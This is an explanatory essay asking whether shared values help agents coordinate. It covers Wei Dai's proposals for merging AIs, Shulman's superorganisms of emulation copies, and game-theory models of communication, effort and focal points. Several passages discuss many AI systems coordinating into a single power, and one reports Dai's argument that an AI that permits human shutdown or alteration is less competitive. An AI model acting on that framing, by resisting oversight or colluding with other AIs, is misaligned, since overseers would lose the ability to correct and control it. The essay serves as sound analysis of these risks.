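# Do shared values reliably improve coordination, and at what cost?

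## What does it mean to share values, and what is in dispute?

Actors coordinate when they fit their actions together so that the result is good for the group. The cells of a body, the employees of a firm and the copies of a computer program all need to do this. One approach is to give every member the same aims. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence disagree about how much that achieves, and the answer affects whether many separate AI systems could come to act as a single power.

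In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and decision theory, argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems will probably coordinate with each other more easily, and in larger numbers, than people can. His main example was merging, in which two AIs with different utility functions (rules that assign higher numbers to outcomes an agent prefers) become one agent that pursues a combination of the two. Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, which would undercut the economist Robin Hanson's hope that such laws would protect people too. He also argued that a safety method that stops an AI from merging would make that AI less competitive. For instance, an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that does not.

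Hanson replied that the claim seemed implausible on its face. Dai quoted an older remark of Hanson's, that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". The remark puzzled Dai, because most real-world coordination costs seemed to him to come from differences in values, and he asked Hanson what the other factors were. Dai also argued more broadly that designers can try out far more kinds of mind than biological evolution has, and that because coordination is useful, someone will eventually build minds that coordinate much better than humans. This is a reason to expect well-coordinated AIs, but it doesn't show whether shared values would be the cause.

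The merging idea itself goes back at least to a mailing-list message. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that can either trade or merge, and suggested that merging would suit AIs better because it spares them repeated bargaining without the lasting management problems of a merged company. The new AI would maximise a weighted average of the two original utility functions:

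U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the first AI's preferences count. The two original AIs would check once, while building the new AI, that it would pursue U, and would then give it all their information and property. For minds that cannot merge, Dai proposed that each rewrite itself to maximise the same U. He expected this to work just as well if someone could verify and enforce the agreement.

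Hanson's remark is relevant mainly to that last variant. A merged AI makes one decision from one body of information, whereas several minds that have each adopted U still have to choose separately, each based on what it knows.

### Where the remark comes from

Hanson first made the remark in October 2011 about brain emulations, which are software that mimics a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman (2010) had argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that emulations would tend to form superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

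Every copy of a saved emulation begins with the same motives and loyalties. An operator can therefore examine one saved state at length, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and then run as many copies as it likes. Experience might later change a copy's values, so Shulman proposed that copies agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state.

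He expected large gains from this. An operator could save an emulation at its most productive moment and start every short task from that state. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs of less than an hour. The operator could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep the best performers. In a competitive market, cheap copying would push wages down to the cost of running the hardware. Even a modest advantage would then let superorganisms outbid emulations that cared about their own survival.

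Shulman also applied the argument to states. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy a rival power, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would face a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas a superorganism would lose members it could soon replace and would treat the loss much like its everyday deletions. Shulman also imagined police forces and armies staffed by copies of one saved state, and joint inspection teams drawn from rival superorganisms to enforce treaties. Enough such agreements could produce a singleton, a single system of global governance able to control competition below it. In an Oxford seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) made the argument about intelligent software in general.

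In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) granted that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, and that creatures with shared values coordinate somewhat better. He doubted nearly every other step in Shulman's argument. As Hanson read him, Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that each part of a large system could store using almost no resources. Hanson thought it far from obvious that anyone could separate values so cleanly from the rest of a large mind. Parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, which may change their values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. In this context, he said that agents with matching values can still coordinate poorly, since many other things affect coordination.

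He also objected to running many short-lived copies of one central emulation. Copies that specialise in different tasks learn different things, which may be hard to combine back into one mind. The emulation with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Hanson expected workers copied from one intensely trained emulation to agree on values more easily. But he thought this effect was naturally limited to the range of tasks for which training a single emulation is worthwhile, and he saw no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

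As evidence for the effect of size, he noted that values are more unified within one brain than within a family or species, and within a team or firm than within a nation or the world. He argued that even if more value sharing were worth its cost, this would imply only that value-sharing groups should be a bit larger than they are now.

The post offers little evidence. Hanson measured nothing and did not list the other factors, so Dai could still ask for them eight years later. In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected to his claim about drift, arguing that the parts of a future system would hardly evolve independently because information travels quickly and easily and their builders would have them pool what they learn. Hanson answered that by "independently" he meant only that nobody could predict one part perfectly from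 the others. The commenter thought this a very demanding standard, and added that a galactic federation could tolerate a few weak rebels. That reply has some force, because small differences in values are easy to expect in any large system, while Hanson's argument needs differences large enough to spoil joint action or to justify the effort of removing them.

### Wanting the same outcome and wanting the same kind of thing

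A reader of Hanson's post raised the further difficulty that if every emulation believed the individual comes first, they would all share a value but would not form a superorganism. "The same values" can therefore describe a group whose values lead its members to act as one, or a group whose shared value keeps them from doing so.

Members of a system have *shared values* when they rank the possible outcomes for the whole system in the same way, regardless of who gets what. They have *symmetric preferences* when each wants the same kind of thing for itself. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only prize in a contest. A psychologist might describe their motives identically, but Ann ranks "Ann wins" above "Ben wins", and Ben ranks them the other way round. If both instead wanted the better player to win, and agreed on who that was, they would share values about the contest even though only one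 of them would get the prize.

The same thing can happen to machines running identical code. If two robots share one charging point and both are programmed to keep "my battery" as full as possible, their interests are opposed, because "my" refers to a different battery in each robot. If both are instead programmed to maximise the total charge in the two batteries, they will rank every outcome the same way, including those in which one of them runs flat. Copying a values file into every part of a system therefore produces shared values only if the file contains no reference to "me", or if each part counts the others as itself.

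Shulman considered this problem in the case of an emulation who cares about her own future selves, including copies made from her, but not about "copy-siblings" that descend from the same ancestor. She would still have a reason to change her descendants' values. If A creates B and C and cares equally about both, A will usually get more of what she wants if B and C care equally about each other. Shulman also cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and exactly rebuilt elsewhere, though he acknowledged that the question covered a person's successors and not copies living side by side. Copying alone is therefore not enough to create a superorganism, because someone also has to choose emulations with the right attitudes towards their copies or train those attitudes into them.

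### Payoffs, equilibria and common knowledge

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes these distinctions exact. A *payoff* is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player. If Ann would rather win a prize than have Ben win it, her payoff might be 1 when she wins and 0 when he does.

Klein and Orsborn's *Coordination in the History of Economics* gives a driving example that illustrates the next two terms. Two drivers each choose a side of the road. If they choose different sides, they crash or block each other. Both find the right side more comfortable because of the position of the steering wheel. In each cell, the first number is the first driver's payoff and the second is the other driver's.

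| | Second driver: left | Second driver: right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver: right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An *equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which no player gains by changing only its own action. Both driving on the right and both driving on the left are equilibria, because a driver who switches alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 0 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second.

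In a *common-interest game*, every combination of actions gives all players the same payoff as each other. The driving game is an example, since the two numbers match in every cell. The contest for the prize doesn't qualify because one player gets 1 and the other gets 0.

Members with shared values face a common-interest game if they also rank gambles alike. Two trustees may both want a charity's fund to be as large as possible and still disagree about a risky investment, because one prefers a sure small gain and the other a chance of a big one.

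A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A manager can make a new meeting time common knowledge by announcing it to the assembled staff, but not by telling each person privately, because then nobody can be sure that the others have heard. Values can also be shared without being common knowledge. Two AIs might have identical utility functions without knowing it, and each might then take precautions against a conflict that neither wants.

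Klein and Orsborn used the driving game to separate two meanings of "coordination", which they call mutual and concatenate. In mutual coordination, each person's action is the best reply to the other's, so two drivers on the left achieve it as fully as two on the right. In concatenate coordination, the parts form a good overall arrangement, and by that standard driving on the right is better. Their searches of five leading economics journals found that the concatenate meaning dominated until game theory spread after about 1960, and that the mutual meaning was dominant by 2001.

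The dispute over shared values requires a demanding definition of *action coordination*, in which members' actions fit together well enough to produce the best outcome the group could reach. Two drivers who settle on the left have the same payoffs and a stable habit, but they don't meet this definition if both would be better off driving on the right.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it because their actions don't fit together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and note that private information can cause either. The failure of a joint project is therefore weak evidence that its members had different goals.

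This matters for Dai's claim that value differences cause most coordination costs, which he offered as an impression. The essay *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* takes the contrary view. One of its examples is a doily maker who knows that customers exist but cannot find them. The maker and the customers do not share values in the strict sense, since the maker wants a higher price and the customers want a lower one. But the sale fails because they never meet, which a change of values would not fix.

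### Three questions in one dispute

The argument between Hanson, Shulman and Dai mixes together three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The first dispute is whether members who share values will take matching actions. Dai expects value differences to account for most coordination failures, and Hanson does not. The driving game rules out the strongest position, that equal payoffs guarantee the best result, but it doesn't show how often real groups get stuck with a worse one.

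Whether values stay matched as a system grows is a separate question. Shulman relied on saved states to keep them fixed across billions of copies, while Hanson expected local adaptation to make them diverge. Growth can also raise coordination costs while values stay the same. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argued that companies' coordination costs grow faster than their number of human employees, which limits their size. This can happen because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people, from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. Dai thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, could loosen the limit on company size. He was still concerned in November 2025, when *Problems I've tried to legibilize* listed high coordination ability, and the concentration of resources and power it could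 bring, among the risks of an economy run by AI.

Keeping values matched also has drawbacks. Shulman's method requires testing, monitoring and constant deletion, and deleting a copy discards whatever it has learned. An operator can save a new snapshot after the learning, as Shulman proposed for longer jobs, but the snapshot will also contain any change in the copy's values. The operator must then test again or accept some drift to keep the knowledge.

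Evidence on these questions comes from several fields, and "values" means something different in each. In biology, two cells have the same interests when natural selection favours behaviour in one that helps the other, which doesn't require either to want anything. Biologists predict this partly from *relatedness*, which measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to carry the same gene variants, with 1 for clones and 0 for random members of a population. A company's culture consists of habits and beliefs held by people who also have careers and families, and an employee can sincerely endorse the firm's mission and still avoid dull work.

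In AI, the word "objective" may refer to the score that developers trained a system to raise, the instructions a user has given it, or the goal that best explains its behaviour, and these can differ within one system. Dai's merging proposal is easiest to picture for AIs with an explicit utility function, though he said he did not want to rely too heavily on that assumption. Two copies of a present-day model can have identical parameters, which a biologist would count as being clones, and still have opposite instructions. If one acts for a buyer and the other for a seller, they would rank the possible sale prices in reverse order.

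## Which coordination problems does sharing values remove?

Many coordination problems arise because someone gains by misleading the others, leaving work to them or holding out for a better deal. Dai's claim that value differences cause most coordination costs is most convincing for these problems, because members who rank outcomes the same way have no motive to do any of these things. Economists have calculated how much the group loses to some of these problems, which measures how much matching values would recover.

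### Honest communication

An expert often wants a slightly different decision from the one that would suit the person they advise. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this with two players. A sender learns a fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who cannot check the message and then chooses an action that affects them both.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe the version that economists most often use. The fact is a number θ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver's action is a number a. The payoffs are:

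Receiver: −(θ − a)²

Sender: −(θ + b − a)²

The receiver does best when a = θ and the sender does best when a = θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. For example, a department head may know that her department needs a budget of θ but want θ + b, while the finance director wants to grant exactly θ.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the department needs 0.4. If the director believed every figure, the head would ask for 0.5. If he allowed for this by subtracting 0.1, she would ask for 0.6. So the director can't trust exact figures. In the most informative equilibrium, the head reports only whether the department's need is below or above 0.3, and the director grants the average need in that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A head who needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, so she doesn't mind which she gets. Heads who need less prefer 0.15 and heads who need more prefer 0.65, so nobody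 gains by lying.

The same condition applies at every boundary between ranges, and it makes each range 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the narrowest has width x, the widths add up to Nx + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since x is greater than 0, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest whole number that satisfies this is

N = ⌈(−1 + √(1 + 2/b)) / 2⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. N is the largest number of messages with distinct meanings that an equilibrium can support.

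| Bias b | Most messages | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0 | no limit (full disclosure) | 0 |

At a bias of 0.25 there is only a single message, which conveys nothing, so the director ignores the head and always grants 0.5. At a bias of 0.01 the error is about 4 per cent as large. So, at least in this model, values don't have to match exactly for communication to provide most of its benefit.

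The figures assume that the players settle on the most informative equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel made the same assumption when they showed that the receiver does better as the two players' preferences become more similar. There is always another equilibrium in which the sender's messages are meaningless and the receiver ignores them, even when b is 0. Shared values remove the reason to mislead, but the players still need a common language. (The model's basic theorem is sound, though Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and replaced it.)

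Dai relied on this effect when he argued that copies of one AGI could ask each other for the information they needed. His example of what goes wrong otherwise was a monopolist who does not know how much each buyer values the product. Suppose the product costs 1 to make and three buyers value it at 10, 6 and 3. The monopolist's best single price is 6, which earns a profit of 10 from two sales. The third buyer goes without, although a sale would have created a gain of 2. If the monopolist knew each buyer's value, it could charge each one slightly less than that value and make all three sales. But buyers who expect this will understate what they would pay. Buyers who cared only about the total gain would have no reason to understate it.

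Other remedies for biased communication may recover less. Blume and colleagues found that random errors in transmission can improve communication. In their example, the bias is 0.1 and the channel replaces one message in 126 with a random one. The players use almost all the available messages to mean "low", and the receiver can't tell which messages are errors. A receiver who hears a low message therefore chooses a somewhat higher action in case it was an error. This brings the action closer to what the sender wants, so the sender can distinguish three ranges instead of two. The receiver's average error falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200, whereas halving the bias would cut it by almost half.

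### Effort

Honest members may still leave the work to others. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed this free-riding in teams that share their output. In the basic case, members see total output but not how hard each person worked.

Suppose a team has n members, output equals their total effort, and an effort of a costs the person who makes it a²/2. Extra effort adds to output at a rate of 1 and to the worker's cost at a rate of a, so the best effort for the team is a = 1. If the members split output equally and care only about themselves, each receives 1/n of the output they add and stops at a = 1/n.

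In a team of ten, everyone therefore works at a tenth of the best level. The team produces 1 when it could produce 10, which leaves 0.95 out of a possible 5 after subtracting the cost of effort. A team of a hundred also produces 1, because everyone's lower effort cancels out the extra members.

Members who value the team's total gain count everything they add, so they choose a = 1 however large the team is. The total has to include everyone's effort costs, because members who cared only about output would work too hard. Partial sharing also helps. If each member of the team of ten values each colleague's income half as much as their own, effort rises from 0.1 to 0.55.

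Dividing the output more cleverly can't achieve the same result. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's paper, proves that no rule that always pays out exactly what the team produces can make the best effort an equilibrium. Suppose one member of a team of n slacks off and output falls slightly. Nobody knows who slacked, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. Total pay would have to fall by about n times what the slacker saved in effort. But it can fall only by the lost output, which near the best effort is about equal to what one slacker saved.

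The team can escape this result by giving up some of its output when it misses a target. In the team of ten, the rule could pay each member 0.9 if output reaches 10 and nothing otherwise. Slacking off would save a member at most 0.5 in effort but cost 0.9 in pay, so nobody gains by doing it alone. Holmstrom argued that an outside owner is useful for enforcing such a scheme, which gives firms that partly separate owners from workers an advantage over partnerships. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that these schemes do not generally produce the best effort when members dislike risk. He also described a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. It achieves the best effort in more cases than any other contract that pays out all the team's output.

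Repeated dealings can also discourage free-riding, because members can respond later to poor results. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) treats repeated dealings and the outside owner as simple solutions when hidden effort is the only problem. It considers hidden effort and hidden information together, using professional cycling to show why teams often face both. In a three-week race, each rider has private knowledge of their fitness on a given day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team once spent its effort supporting a leader who was unwell while he was strong. Riders who cared only about the team's result would have no reason to slack off or to hide a bad day.

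### Bargaining and enforcement

Members with different values can still cooperate by making deals. In 2008, Dai compared trading with merging and listed the drawbacks of trading as bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because of private information. He hoped merged AIs would avoid the lasting problem of agency costs, which arise in companies because managers and employees don't fully share the owners' aims. He also expected it to be much easier to check a new AI during its construction than to prove what code an existing one is running.

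The merged AI would have to combine beliefs as well as preferences. If one AI thought a flood had a 10 per cent chance and the other thought 30 per cent, equal weights would give the merged AI an estimate of 20 per cent. For minds that rewrite themselves instead of merging, Dai suggested that a trusted third party could verify the change. He noted that relying on a third party might stop groups from combining into one, because the last two groups would have no third party to trust.

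Before merging, the two AIs still have to bargain over how much weight each one's preferences get. Each does better with more weight on its own preferences, so each has a reason to exaggerate what it could achieve alone. After the merger, they have nothing left to bargain over. If they had shared values from the beginning, they would not have needed to bargain at all.

A more basic objection is that an AI may have no explicit utility function to merge or show to others. Developers build present-day models by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody knows how to read a complete ranking of outcomes from those numbers. Dai anticipated part of this objection. He had argued elsewhere that intelligence is not simply maximising something, and gave answering philosophical questions as an example of a goal that doesn't fit. He suggested that an AI might achieve such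 goals first and treat the rest of its work as maximisation. Even if he is right, the other AI still needs evidence of what the first one is trying to maximise.

### Economies of scale

Dai's 2019 argument about company size avoids this objection. Dai imagined a company whose workers are all copies of an AGI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. The copies don't need a utility function that anyone can read. They share values in the sense defined earlier because they all try to do what the same person wants.

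He listed several reasons why larger companies can be more efficient. They can spread fixed costs over more output, and some products become more useful as more people use them. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging. Suppose one company makes engines at a cost of 2 each, and a second puts them in boats at no further cost. At a price of P, customers buy 10 − P boats. If each company maximises its own profit, the engine maker charges 6 per engine, the boat maker charges 8 per boat, and they sell two boats for a joint profit of 12. A merged company that values engines at their cost will lower the boat price to 6, sell four boats and raise the total profit to 16.

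Human managers may prevent a merged company from achieving this. If the head of the engine division earns a bonus on the division's profit, she has a reason to charge the boat division 6 again. Dai expected AGI workers to eliminate almost all such costs within a company, along with the cost of auditing employees and the effort people spend proving their worth to their bosses. He saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy. He feared that some countries would therefore nationalise their productive resources and put them under a single AGI, and that other countries would struggle to compete.

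The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in his book *Superintelligence* that an AI made of loyal parts could also keep secrets more easily than a human organisation, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe. A commenter quoted the book in reply to Dai.

Dai went too far in listing inferior equilibria in general among the costs that shared values would remove. The two drivers who settle on the less comfortable side of the road are in such an equilibrium, and matching their values more closely can't get them out of it.

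Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that in his experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex to understand, rather than that he disagreed with its aims. Dai replied that a company with fully aligned workers could run its divisions almost as separate companies, with a chief executive who looked for rare opportunities to coordinate them. Shah pointed out that if each division became a monopoly, the company would have no rival supplier to turn to when one performed badly. Dai thought separate accounts would reveal a loss-making division, though he admitted that judging its value to the rest of the company could be difficult. Shah became more convinced that conflicts of interest were a bigger problem than the others. Neither of them offered measurements, and Dai warned against predicting the future from theory, noting that many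 intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets.

They agreed that the argument would not apply to an economy of specialised AI services, each optimised for its own task. Conflicts of interest could arise between those services as they do between people. The gains Dai predicted therefore depend on the AIs having a common aim, and replacing human workers with software would not be enough.

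### Matching preferences and the ability to cooperate

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a way to separate the effects of shared preferences from those of abilities. In a delegation game, each person (a principal) hands all decisions to one machine (an agent), and the machines then interact.

In their example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a seafront road. A car alone on its road gets a payoff of 6 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff to 3 on the motorway or 0 on the seafront. The motorway is better whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one took the seafront instead, the payoffs would be 6 and 2, for an average of 4. Ideally both would get 6, but they cannot both have the motorway to themselves.

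The cars' average is therefore 3 below the ideal. Of this, 2 comes from their conflicting preferences, which cooperation could not remove, and 1 comes from their failure to reach the best available outcome.

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| | Alignment | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. 1 means identical and 0 means opposite. | How well an agent responds to what the others do, from its worst response (0) to its best (1). |
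| **Collective** | How closely the agents' preferences match the welfare of the whole group. 1 means that all agents have identical preferences. | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close by working together. |

Collective alignment (CA) thus measures shared values among the agents. Collective capabilities (CC) cover anything that helps them cooperate, including communication, binding commitments and social norms. The two cars score 0 on collective capabilities when both take the motorway, and would score 1 if they arranged for one to take the seafront. The four measures are independent, in that for any value of one, there is a game in which it takes that value while the other three stay the same.

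The central results limit how much the principals can lose. They are simplest when every agent has its principal's exact payoffs and always makes its best response. Then

ideal welfare − achieved welfare ≤ c(1 − CA) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)

Here w* is the average payoff in the best outcome, w₀ is the average payoff in the worst equilibrium, and c depends on how strong the players' preferences are. Perfect collective alignment makes the first term zero, so the best available outcome is also the ideal one, but it doesn't change the second term. The drivers who settle on the wrong side of the road lose half of what they could have had, and the second term accounts for all of that loss.

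The second term can be large even when preferences match almost perfectly. Sourbut and colleagues prove that there are two-player games with collective alignment as close to 1 as one likes, agents that perfectly serve their principals, and a single equilibrium that loses nearly everything. The traveller's dilemma is a well-known example. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, and they would get 100 each if both named 100. But each gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both name 2. Raising the upper limit makes their preferences even more similar relative to the stakes, but increases the loss.

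This result is less favourable to value sharing than Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a small bias did little harm. The benefit of bringing values closer together therefore depends on the game, and in some games a tiny remaining difference can ruin the outcome. Individual mistakes can be just as damaging. Sourbut and colleagues show that in some games where every exact equilibrium is ideal, agents whose responses are very slightly less than optimal can still end up close to the worst possible welfare.

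They also tested the measures in more ordinary cases, using random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9 and averaged over 25 games at each step. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment made more difference than capabilities, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the theoretical limits became less precise. Because the experimenters set the simulated agents' capabilities directly, the results support the mathematics but don't show how well real AI agents cooperate.

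Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the four measures from limited observations in 100 random games, and found alignment far easier to estimate than capabilities. An observer who knows the payoffs of some outcomes can compare the agents' preferences directly, but judging capabilities requires knowing how much better or worse the agents could have done. The observer would also need to watch the agents both alone and as a group, because how well they do in one setting doesn't reveal how well they would do in the other.

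## Why can members who want the same outcome still act at cross purposes?

Members who rank every outcome in the same way still choose their own actions, and how good each action is depends on what the others do. Suppose two plans are equally good as long as everyone follows the same one, and the members cannot communicate. If each of n members picks a plan at random, the chance that all of them pick the first plan is (1/2)ⁿ, and the chance that all of them pick the second is the same. They therefore match with probability

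2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n)

which is 0.5 for two members and about 0.002 for ten. Nobody in this group has a reason to lie, shirk or haggle, so bringing their values closer together could not help them.

Having more plans to choose from makes this worse. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) considers players who each choose the plan that would be best if everybody followed it. Economists call this Kantian reasoning, after Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act as they would want everyone to act. It works well when one plan is best. But when r plans tie, k players who pick among them at random can end up with as little as 1/r^(k−1) of what they would have had if they had all picked the same one. With five players and three equally good plans, that is 1/81.

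A shared random number prevents the loss. If all the players see one coin toss, they can follow the first plan on heads and the second on tails. Istrate also describes a version for two players without a public coin. Each tosses a coin, they exchange results, and the combination determines which plan they follow. This only works if they have agreed on the procedure beforehand and have a way to communicate.

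Members who want the same outcome can still act at cross purposes when that outcome requires them to do different things. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the example of two drivers who meet at a crossing. Both get 1 if one goes and the other stops, and both get 0 if they do the same thing. A rule such as "always go" fails because it gives both drivers the same instruction. A large population of drivers who can't tell their roles apart will settle into half going and half stopping, so half of all meetings fail. A traffic light fixes this by showing the two drivers different colours, so one rule (go on green, stop on red) makes them act differently. Identical copies of a program would need a similar signal.

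Failure is more likely with more people. Istrate discusses a puzzle by the writer Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 people can each send their name to a referee, and someone wins a prize only if exactly one name arrives. In the original, each person wants the prize, but suppose they all just want somebody to win it. If they have no way to tell themselves apart, their best strategy is for each to send their name with probability 1/20. Exactly one name then arrives with probability (19/20)¹⁹, or about 0.38, so the group fails more often than it succeeds. If they all had the same numbered list of names, only the first person on it would need to send theirs, and the group would succeed every time.

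### Obvious choices and focal points

Matching should be easier when one plan is clearly better. The driving game described earlier, in which the drivers each get 2 if both choose the right and 1 if both choose the left, is a Hi-Lo game. Bardsley and colleagues reported in 2010 that more than 96 per cent of players in such games coordinated on the better option.

Standard game theory has trouble explaining their success. A driver who thinks the other will choose the right with probability q expects a payoff of 2q from choosing the right and 1 − q from choosing the left, so the right is better only if q is above 1/3. Her estimate of q should depend on what the other driver expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end.

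Some writers, including Martin Hollis and Michael Bacharach, have suggested that people escape this regress through *team reasoning*, in which each person asks "what should we do?" and then does their part of the answer. Ross, in *Coordination and the Foundations of Social Intelligence*, notes that this makes many economists uneasy because it seems to require people to forget their own interests. Members with shared values have no conflicting interests to forget, but each could still reason as an individual who is unsure what the others will do, so shared values don't guarantee team reasoning.

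When no plan is better than the rest, people can often coordinate by choosing the one that stands out. This is called a *focal point*, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Ross imagines a couple in the days before mobile phones who agree in the morning to see a film together but forget to say where. Each might go to the largest cinema, the most central one or the one nearest their home. They will meet only if they both choose by the same principle.

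According to Ross, Schelling saw that players can know each other's options and preferences completely and still fail to coordinate, because they also need to know what the others will notice and expect. They get this knowledge from shared culture and psychology. Ross therefore distinguishes problems caused by selfish people who are tempted to free-ride from problems caused by people who lack the information they need to work as a team. Shared values remove the temptation to free-ride, but the couple at the cinemas had trouble because they lacked information.

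Schelling thought that finding a focal point might depend "more on poetry or humor than on mathematics", but Kets, Kager and Sandroni (2022) model the process in *The Value of a Coordination Game*. Each of two players starts with an impulse towards one of two actions, perhaps because its name stands out. Each then works out the best response to the other's impulse, then the best response to that response, and so on until the choice stops changing. In the model, a player who feels drawn to an action thinks the other probably does too. Under this and some other assumptions, the process always settles, but two players with different impulses can still end up choosing different actions.

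Kets and colleagues distinguish such mismatches from cases where players match on a worse plan. Both count as miscoordination in the sense used so far, but fixing one can cause the other. Suppose nobody invests in a project because nobody expects anyone else to. A small subsidy may persuade some people but not others. Those who invest can then find that others haven't, and people may be worse off on average than when nobody invested, even after counting the subsidy.

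### When the lowest effort decides the result

Matching is harder when the better plan is also riskier. In the *minimum-effort game*, each member chooses how hard to work, and the group's output depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. A convoy, similarly, can travel only as fast as its slowest ship. Crawford traces the game to a story Jean-Jacques Rousseau published in 1755 about hunters who can catch a stag if they all cooperate, or rabbits if each hunts alone.

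The author's own calculation, which follows, shows what shared values change. Suppose each of n members chooses whether to work hard. If all of them do, each receives a benefit of 1. Working hard lowers a member's payoff by 1/2 whatever the others do. Let p be a member's confidence that any one colleague will work hard, and suppose colleagues decide independently. The chance that all n − 1 colleagues work hard is then p^(n−1).

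A self-interested member weighs an expected benefit of p^(n−1) against a cost of 1/2, and so works hard if

p^(n−1) > 1/2

A member who values the group's total counts the benefit to all n members, and so works hard if n·p^(n−1) > 1/2, or

p^(n−1) > 1/(2n)

| Members | Confidence needed, self-interested | Confidence needed, valuing the group's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
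| 15 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.948 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 0.9924 |

Members who share values need less confidence in one another before they will work hard, but the confidence they need still rises with the size of the group. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that each colleague will work hard would do so herself in a group of 15 if she valued the group's total payoff, but not if she valued only her own. In a group of 100 she would hold back in either case. Her effort is wasted if even one colleague holds back, and a member who cares about the group counts that waste as a loss to the group.

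Low effort can also persist among members with shared values once they expect it of each other. If two of them are holding back, neither can raise the group's minimum effort alone, so each would be right to think that working harder would only waste the group's effort.

### What happened in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on this game are those of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. As Crawford describes them, groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. After every round, the experimenters announced the lowest choice. Each student earned

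$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

so a unit of effort cost half the benefit it brought when everyone made it, as in the calculation above. Some of the resulting payoffs were:

| Own effort | Lowest effort 7 | Lowest effort 4 | Lowest effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

There are seven equilibria, one for each effort level that everyone might choose. Everyone prefers the one at 7, which pays almost twice as much as the one at 1. But a student who chooses 7 earns only $0.10 if anyone else in the group chooses 1.

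The students' choices varied widely at first, then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of them were choosing 1. The experimenters then made effort free for several groups, which removed the risk in choosing 7. In the first of these rounds 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 per cent did, so the students evidently understood the game. But within five rounds of the cost returning, 84 per cent were choosing 1. Their recent success had not given them enough confidence in each other to keep choosing 7.

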